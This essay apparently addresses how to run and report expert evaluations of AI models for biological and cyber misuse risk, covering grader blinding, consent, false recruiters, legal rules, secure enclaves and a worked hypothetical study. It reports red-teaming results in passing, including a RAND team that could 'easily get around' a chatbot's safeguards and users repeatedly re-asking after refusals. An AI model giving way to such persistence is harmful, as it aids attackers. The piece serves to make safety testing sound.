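Dividing a dangerous plan among graders mainly prevents one careless, hacked or bribed person from leaking all of it. Suppose each of ten graders has a 1% chance of leaking what she has seen, independently of the others. If all ten see the whole plan, the chance that it leaks is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the organiser divides the plan into five parts and shows each part to two graders, the chance that some part leaks is still about 10%. But the whole plan leaks only if at least one grader in every pair leaks. The chance of that is about three in a billion. The real risk is much higher, because somebody could break into the organiser's files, which contain all five parts.

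A grader who sees only part of a plan can also misjudge it. Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product. One team scored 4.50 out of 9 for operations, the second-highest among the 12 main teams, but only 1.25 for biology, the lowest. Its combined score was 2.37, and its operational plans relied on mistaken biology. A security expert who saw only the operational half might have rated this plan among the most dangerous. At least one grader therefore has to see both halves, or be told what is wrong with the half they can't see.

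Taken literally, the rule would also justify hiding the developer's name, since a grader can mark a plan without it. But she may need the name to decide whether to accept the work and to find out whether the law and her employer allow it.

### What hiding the developer's name adds

Naming a model alongside its weaknesses helps attackers choose which model to use. If a report shows that one leading chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons while another agrees after a few attempts, anyone who knows which is which can go straight to the weaker one.

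In their RAND study, Mouton and colleagues called the two chatbots "LLM A" and "LLM B" and didn't name the AI companies they thanked for providing access. Most teams with model A complained that it was unhelpful, and the chat logs showed that it refused many detailed questions. Model B discussed an attack more readily, and one team reported that the team could "easily get around its safeguards". Those remarks would have been more useful to an attacker if the study had named the models. The researchers also altered the prompts in the conversations they published so that readers couldn't copy the methods.

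Withholding a model's name gives less protection when an attacker can easily try every model. Suppose he knows that one of five public chatbots is weak, but not which. If he tries them in random order, he will reach the weak one on the third try on average, so knowing its name would save him two tries. That isn't much if each try takes an afternoon, but it matters more if each takes weeks. The name also matters more if the developer has published the model's weights, because people who have downloaded a flawed version can keep using it after the developer releases a better one.

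Mouton and colleagues gave a different reason for leaving out the names. They were studying language models in general and didn't want single examples to create "misconceptions about the inherent risk or quality of any given model". Compared with plans made using only the internet, those made with model A scored 0.12 points higher on average and those made with model B scored 0.56 points lower. These results support the researchers' caution, since each average came from only four teams and neither difference was statistically significant. The study is therefore a good example of anonymous publication, but not of hiding names to keep attackers away.

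Leaving out the names also had drawbacks. Model B's customers couldn't learn from the report that its safeguards seemed weaker, and its developer escaped public criticism. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the test on the same models. Walsh (2024) noted in a critique for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the report didn't identify either chatbot.

Cybersecurity researchers often handle this conflict by telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after a set period, commonly 90 days. AI evaluators could likewise wait a set period before publishing a model's name, at least when the developer can fix the weakness.

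RAND was more open in its 2026 study of cyberattacks. Aguirre and colleagues named the UK's AI Security Institute as the client and listed five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The study's summary gives these figures for all the models together, so it doesn't show which was easiest to misuse. For most studies, naming the models but combining their results seems a better compromise than anonymity.

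### Hiding names from participants

Researchers can withhold a model's name from readers and still tell participants. Mouton and colleagues don't say whether their 45 participants knew which models they were using. The teams worked through a custom chat interface, which could have concealed the name, but each team was meant to include someone with experience of language models, who might have recognised the model anyway. All the participants came from RAND or its partner Gryphon Scientific, so they presumably knew who was running the study. The study offers no evidence that withholding this information from participants makes a project safer.

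Hiding the model's name from experts still has some advantages. Fewer people could connect a weakness with a particular model, and spies might have less reason to target an expert who couldn't identify the model she had tested. If she accidentally leaked a jailbreak, whoever found it would have to work out which model it worked on.

The benefits of secrecy are probably small compared with the risks an organiser has already accepted. An organiser who trusts a virologist to correct a plan for a biological attack should be able to trust her with a company's name. Keeping an unreleased model secret from rivals is a commercial concern.

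### False recruiters

An expert who doesn't know the client can't check that it is legitimate. In June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint bulletin, the first of its kind, about spies who use job sites. According to the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, Chinese military intelligence officers or their affiliates pose as employees of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. They advertise for analysts, then press successful candidates for non-public information on behalf of unspecified clients. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports thousands of these advertisements.

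The bulletin is about people with access to sensitive government or other privileged information, and its examples are defence and foreign policy analysts, not AI evaluators. But the method it describes looks uncomfortably like ordinary recruitment for AI work, since a genuine contractor may also advertise online, pay well for specialist knowledge and decline to name its client.

A false recruiter could exploit this resemblance by sending a chemist a flawed procedure, telling her that a chatbot had written it and asking her to correct the mistakes as part of a safety test. She would believe she was helping to prevent an attack while supplying the knowledge the attacker lacked. A confidentiality agreement might stop her from asking a colleague whether the project was real. This example is hypothetical, but the recruiter would need little more than a plausible website and some money.

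If the invitation names the client, the chemist can check the offer by contacting the company through its public website, rather than through the details in the invitation, and asking whether it commissioned the work. The name alone doesn't prove that the offer is genuine, because an impostor can use a real company's name.

The risk from a false recruiter depends on the expert's job. A grader who returns only a number from 1 to 9 tells him very little, but an elicitor who rewrites a failed step could give him exactly what he needs. Organisers of elicitation therefore have the weakest case for hiding the client, even though their material is the most sensitive.

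### Dual-use research rules

The client's identity can also affect what an expert may legally do. The American rules on dual-use research, which could be used for both good and serious harm, changed in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the new policy replaced one from 2024. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for certain international research.

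The policy treats work done entirely on computers more leniently. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a passage stating that purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, is not prohibited "unless it involves an entity of concern". The same work with a model could therefore be allowed or prohibited depending on the client.

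The policy's duties fall on researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*. But Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that privately funded research may be affected too. A university virologist should therefore ask her employer whether the policy applies before taking a private contract. Using a model to design genetic sequences is much more likely to count as research than grading an attack plan, which may not count.

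Her employer may also need the client's name. ASPR explains that before the work can go ahead, each entity involved must review the research and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories. If the policy covers the contract, a university can't honestly attest to that without knowing whether the client is an entity of concern. The details may still be unsettled, since NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave federal agencies 120 days to publish guidance, which ended in November.

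Britain has had no single equivalent of the American policy. Research funders and universities review dual-use work, and separate laws ban biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Act 2023 is also relevant to false recruiters. A person can commit an offence under it by doing something that she ought reasonably to have known may materially assist a foreign intelligence service's activities relating to the UK. An expert who accepts an unnamed client without asking questions therefore takes a legal risk as well as a moral one.

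### Export controls

Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, emailing controlled technical information abroad is an export. So is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, unless that person is a permanent resident or has protected status such as asylum. British controls also cover electronic transfers, and they restrict technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction. A British exporter who suspects that unlisted technology is meant for such weapons also needs a licence, unless reasonable enquiries satisfy her that it isn't.

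Published information is generally exempt from the American rules, so an expert who summarises textbooks for a client should have no difficulty. But organisers hire experts partly for their unpublished knowledge. A chemist's unpublished correction to a procedure could be controlled even if the rest of the procedure is public. A score given without further detail is almost certainly not controlled.

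To work out her export control duties, an expert needs to know what kind of information she will supply, who will receive it, where they are and how they will use it. If she sends her work to a contractor in her own country, the duty to obtain a licence for any later export may fall mainly on the contractor, but she can't assume that the contractor has met it. If the contractor is abroad, she is the exporter. Her university's export control office can usually advise her, but it will probably first ask who the client is.

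A contractor could tell that office the client's name in confidence, and the office could check it without telling the chemist. This would answer much of the legal objection to blinding, but it wouldn't satisfy her moral interest in knowing whom she works for. It also wouldn't help a self-employed expert, who has no such office.

### Protecting information without hiding the client

Organisers can protect dangerous material more directly by vetting participants than by withholding a company's name. They can confirm each person's identity, qualifications and links to other organisations, as Amazon did. Vetting reduces the chance that an attacker joins the panel, although strict nationality rules could exclude some of the best experts. Experts should also be able to verify the organiser before they hand over passport scans or details of past employers, because a fake recruiter could use a background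 check as an excuse to collect them.

Developers can vet experts without requiring government clearance. Mouton and colleagues used no classified information and required no security clearances, but they kept all the work on a protected network. RAND and Gryphon already employed the participants, which must have made them easier to check than people a contractor recruits online.

An advisory board can decide what is safe to publish. Active Site's trial had one, and a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended boards that include scientists and specialists in the relevant field, such as national security advisers for a study of bioterrorism. The board can remove a working jailbreak or an expert's correction from a report while leaving in the developer's name. Its members should include people who don't work for the developer, because a board of employees might mistake an embarrassing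 finding for a dangerous one.

Restricted reporting gives different readers different amounts of detail. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw documentation as a question of "granularity and audience" rather than a choice between openness and secrecy. The public could learn who paid for a study, how many people took part and how long they had. The developer and a government institute could receive the jailbreaks, and only the people fixing a particular safeguard might need the full conversations.

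Studies often leave out much more than they must to protect dangerous knowledge. One interviewee complained that developers' published reports may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned an attack in detail. Those facts would rarely help an attacker, but readers can't interpret the result without them. Before they start, researchers can negotiate the right to publish such details, though Paskov and colleagues caution that the terms may depend on how much the researchers rely on the developer.

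## Study designs that combine blinding with consent

An organiser can give experts a real chance to refuse while withholding the facts that would bias their work. No single arrangement does this reliably, so most studies will need to combine several.

### Before an expert agrees

The organiser can start by listing the companies that might have made the model, so that experts who object to any of them can decline. A longer list makes the developer harder to guess but loses more experts. Suppose 10% of biologists object to each company, and that these objections are independent. Naming only the real developer would lose 10% of the panel, a list of two would lose 19%, and a list of four would lose 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Actual losses from a list would probably be smaller, since people who object to one AI company often object to others.

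All four companies named also have to be plausible developers of the model. If only one of them is about to release a model, experts who follow the news will know whose model they are evaluating. The invitation should add that the other three may not be involved in the study.

An expert can also state her objections before anyone offers her work. She lists on a form the companies she won't work for and the uses she won't allow, such as training or marketing, and the organiser sends her only projects that fit. She can then object to one company and still work for others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends something similar for trials: separate consent for each use of the data, no pre-ticked boxes, and questions to check that people have understood.

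The form can reveal what the organiser wants to hide, because an expert who excludes three of four possible developers will know who the client is if she is invited. Her answers are also sensitive. A contractor could use them to avoid people it finds awkward, and in Europe a refusal to do military work may reveal political or philosophical beliefs, which the GDPR protects more strictly than the details on a CV. Somebody other than the client should therefore hold the forms. The organiser should also count the exclusions, because they change the make-up of a panel just as refusals do.

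The expert should agree in advance to anything being withheld and know when she will be told. "Until launch" could mean never, because companies delay and cancel models. "Two weeks after the last grade, and no later than 1 June" gives her a deadline she can hold the organiser to. The client has to sign the same terms, because otherwise the organiser may reach June and still need the client's permission to name it.

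### While the work is under way

Someone has to know who the client and the experts are, and this can be an intermediary such as a university or a nonprofit. The intermediary can recruit the panel, hold the exclusion forms and keep the key that links each text to its source. It can also check experts' conflicts of interest against the client's name and confirm to an expert's employer that the client is genuine.

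But an intermediary that wants more work from the client may choose a friendly panel or interpret the rules in the client's favor. Choosing experts at random from a list of qualified people, as Robertson proposed for courts, would prevent the intermediary from choosing a friendly panel. A contract that pays it the same fee whatever the result would help prevent biased interpretations of the rules.

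Using different experts as attackers and graders lets the attackers know which model they are testing while the graders stay blind to it. But this takes more experts, who may be scarce, and exposes more people to dangerous material. Graders who are assessing the finished plan should see only the plan, because the conversation that produced it could reveal which model was used.

An independent reviewer can check the organiser's claims before recruitment begins. She reads the contracts and the invitation, learns every fact withheld from the experts, and considers whether disclosing each one would bias any of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, allows a similar arrangement. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent party, which then vouches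 for them.

The reviewer needs the power to stop the study or tell the experts the truth, since otherwise she can only complain. She also cannot refuse on an expert's behalf. Even if she finds the invitation honest, an expert who knew everything she knows might still have thought the work was wrong. Experts therefore need a debriefing and a chance to withdraw their work.

### Why withdrawal has to come early

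A right to withdraw protects an expert much less once the developer has used her data. If a company trains a safety filter on her marks and thousands of other examples, each mark changes the filter slightly, and nobody can pick out her share afterwards. The company could retrain the filter without her marks, but is unlikely to do so for one person. It could also try to make the model "unlearn" them. McCaslin and colleagues note that attackers may be able to recover dangerous knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. Removing one person's marks is a different problem, but this is still a reason to be wary of claims that unlearning has worked.

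A release decision is just as hard to undo. Suppose 20 graders give a model an average danger score of 5.2, below the company's threshold of 5.3, and the company releases the model. A grader who gave it 3.0 then learns who the client was and withdraws the score. The average of the other 19 is 5.32, so the model should have failed, but the public is already using it.

The remedy is to debrief experts as soon as they finish and share nothing with the developer until the withdrawal period ends. Two weeks would usually be enough. This delays the developer, but McCaslin and colleagues already want model reports to state how long the company had to interpret the results before deployment. A company that allows no time for withdrawal probably allows little time for interpretation too.

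The developer should hear about urgent dangers the day they are found, such as an easy way to get a released model to help with a nerve agent. The invitation should explain this exception and tell experts that they can't withdraw such findings once the developer has them.

### What the DeepMind pilot hid

Holding data back works only if the developer can't see it in the meantime. When an expert types a prompt into a company's model, the prompt normally goes to the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep it, but even an honest company can accidentally include test questions in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

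Google DeepMind used its "double-blind" pilot of August 2026 to try to prevent these leaks by technical means. Two outside organisations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, a group that builds benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

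Without special technology, either the evaluator has to show the developer its prompts or the developer has to hand over its weights. The pilot put the prompts and the weights inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the cloud provider can't read.

1. One side rents the machine. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
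2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects, to make sure that nobody has added a program that copies the data out.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
4. The test runs only after both sides have approved the code, and the results go to whoever they agreed should have them.

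According to OpenMined, whose software managed the process, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to its prompts.

Everyone involved knew which model it was. The enclave protected the weights and the test questions by encrypting them, and an alias for the model would not have made them any safer. A developer that uses an enclave can therefore hardly argue that it must hide its name from experts to protect these secrets.

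An enclave can also make a company's promise not to reuse prompts more credible, because the company can't train on prompts it never receives. But it doesn't prevent bias in grading. AVERI's staff, for example, knew they were judging a Google model. An organiser worried about developer bias could give the decrypted responses to other graders, labelled only with a code.

The protection in the pilot was weaker than the word "cryptographic" might suggest. In theory, the cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to read the data. But Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues are open about these gaps, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code before it accepted the arrangement. Experts also deserve to hear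 about such gaps from organisers before they agree to take part.

The method isn't yet ready for the largest models. In an earlier trial, OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset (OpenMined, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The 2026 pilot tested a real product, but a light one that ran on a single graphics processor, while the biggest models need many linked machines. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. Getting people to agree on contracts and to review code was the slow part.

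### A study with 40 biologists

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have an unreleased model and want to know how much it would help a trained biologist plan how to recover a virus from synthetic DNA. The companies and all the numbers are invented. Alder and Birch share the cost and hire a university as the intermediary. The biologists work on harmless viruses, although McCaslin and colleagues caution that a harmless substitute may not reproduce the real threat exactly.

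Sixteen of the 40 biologists write protocols and the other 24 grade them. Each writer produces three protocols for three different viruses, one with Alder's model, one with Birch's and one with only the internet, in random order. Three graders mark each of the 48 protocols from 0 to 10. Each grader marks six protocols, two from each source.

The university names both companies in the invitation. It doesn't need a longer list, because the graders will be judging both companies' models and only have to be blind to which protocol came from which. The invitation also tells the biologists that:

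- the companies are paying, and will use the scores to decide whether to release the models;
- the companies may train safety filters on a biologist's work only if she ticks a separate box;
- graders won't learn the source of each protocol until two weeks after the debriefing, and no later than 1 June;
- the university will tell the companies about urgent dangers immediately.

The university invites 64 people. Ten decline because they object to Alder or Birch, six are too busy, and eight have ties to one of the companies or fail a background check. That leaves 40. The table shows what everyone learns and when.

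| Role | At recruitment | During the work | At the debriefing | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Both companies, the purpose, the uses and what graders won't know | Which model they are using, its version and its safeguards | Anything that has changed since they signed | The results |
| Graders | The same as the writers | The protocols and marking guide, but not the sources | Anything that has changed since they signed | The source of each protocol, and the results |
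| University | Everything, including who declined and why | Everything, including the key to the sources | Who objects | The results |
| Statistician | The study design | Scores under code numbers | Which marks to remove | The key, once the analysis plan is final |
| Independent reviewer | The contracts and the invitation | The key and any complaints | The objections, without names | The draft report |
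| Alder and Birch | The design and the terms | Urgent dangers only | Nothing more | The results, and any work that biologists let them use for training |

The writers know which model they are using because they have to get the best out of it. A writer who dislikes Birch might try less hard with its model, so the university gives every protocol the same eight hours and records how many prompts each writer sends. A large difference between the models would suggest unequal effort, though one model may just need fewer prompts. The design is weakest in how it protects the prompts from the companies. The models are too large for an enclave like the one in the pilot, so the university relies on contracts that forbid the companies to store or read the prompts.

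Before grading starts, the university shuffles the protocols, copies each into the same template and deletes any mention of AI. Once a grader's mark is final, she guesses whether the writer had AI help and, if so, from which company's model, and gives her reason.

Graders make 96 guesses about protocols written with AI. They correctly guess "AI" in 56, guess "no AI" in 24 and don't know in 16, so the blinding index is (56 − 24) ÷ 96, or 0.33. Of their 48 guesses about protocols written using the internet, 26 are right, 14 are wrong and 8 are unsure, which gives an index of 0.25. But when graders correctly guess "AI", they name the right company in only 30 of the 56 cases, or 54%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

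The graders could therefore often recognise AI help but couldn't tell whose AI it was. The comparison between Alder and Birch is well protected from developer bias, while the comparison between AI and the internet is less secure. If the university had decided in advance to treat an index above 0.3 as a failure of blinding, it would have to warn readers that graders' expectations may have affected the measured uplift, whatever reasons they gave for their guesses.

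Two days before the grading ends, Birch announces a contract to supply a surveillance agency. The university reports this at the debriefing, and one grader objects. She could withdraw all her marks, withdraw only those for Birch's protocols, or leave them in the study but forbid any other use. She chooses to withdraw only the Birch marks. The university removes the two marks without telling her which they are, and pays her in full.

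She doesn't learn the sources or the results until the two weeks are over, but she can object to Birch without knowing them. If she knew that her marks had made Birch look dangerous, she might keep them for that reason, or withdraw them to help the company.

The two missing marks make little difference. If the other 46 marks for Birch average 6.0, the overall average would have been 5.75 if both missing marks had been 0, and 6.17 if both had been 10. Removing marks from only one company could bias the comparison if she is stricter than her colleagues, so the statistician also runs it without her other four marks.

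If a writer withdrew, the study would lose three protocols and nine marks. The plan should therefore specify how many people can withdraw before too little data is left. If six graders left over the surveillance contract, the university might have to recruit replacements or call the study inconclusive. Either would be expensive, but the companies would have learnt before the launch that a quarter of the graders didn't want to help one of them.

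The study is also too small to detect modest differences. If the gap between a writer's Alder and Birch scores has a standard deviation of 2 points across writers, the 95% interval for the average gap extends about 1.1 points in each direction. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter test for new claims about cause and effect (p < 0.005), and the average gap would have to be at least 1.6 points to pass it.

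### What a system card should report

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. When people grade a test, the report should give the graders' qualifications and employers and explain how the developer recruited them. It should also say whether the grading was blinded, how many people graded each answer and how closely the graders agreed.

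The questions in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard are good, but "blinded" is ambiguous. In the standard's example, graders don't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, though they might still know which company's model it was. None of the criteria covers what the experts knew about the client, the purpose or later reuse, so a report could get full marks even if its graders had no idea who they were working for. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard for benchmarks, not for red teaming or uplift studies, although they recommend ethics review and an advisory board for the latter.

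None of the companies met all of the existing criteria when researchers first checked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used 23 criteria to compare three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. All three companies published their reports before the standard existed. The comparison is also old by now, and later reports may be better.

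Reed and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose a single answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Readers might likewise interpret a score differently if they learned what the graders knew.

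Other guidance fills some of the gaps. *Principles and Guidelines* asks trials to report separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts were blinded, and to disclose any support from a company whose product is being tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. These disclosures help readers judge a result, but neither document requires the organiser to report what it told the experts.

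The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice gives developers a reason to report blinding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that the code's Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a measured difference comes from the thing under study, such as access to AI, rather than from something else, such as the graders' expectations. A developer will find this harder to demonstrate if it doesn't report what its graders knew. Consent is a separate matter, because a study can produce valid and reproducible results with experts who would have refused to take part if they had known who the client was. The network's own guidance covers only automated tests, not red teaming, expert assessment or uplift studies, where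 experts do most of the work.

A system card would need only a few extra lines. For the invented study, they might read:

- A university recruited 40 biologists, 16 to write protocols and 24 to grade them. Of 64 people invited, 10 declined because they objected to a developer.
- Before agreeing, all of them knew both developers, who was paying, the purpose and every planned use of their work.
- Until two weeks after the debriefing, graders did not know which protocols came from which model or from no model.
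- Graders often recognised AI help (blinding index 0.33) but could not tell whose model it was.
- One grader withdrew two of the 144 marks. The developers had not yet received any data.
- An independent reviewer saw the contracts and the data and confirms these statements.

If the attackers in a red-teaming exercise knew which model they were attacking, the report could leave out the lines on blinding. If a line would reveal something dangerous, the developer could show the details to the reviewer and publish only the reviewer's confirmation, as STREAM allows. None of these lines would reveal how to make a weapon or get past a safeguard. They also wouldn't replace anything a developer has to publish under the EU code or SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

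The second line matters most for consent, and the developer should write it in plain words, such as "Graders did not know who the client was and will not be told." Readers learn nothing from "Experts received appropriate information." If the developer is too embarrassed to publish the plain version, it can tell the graders who the client was.
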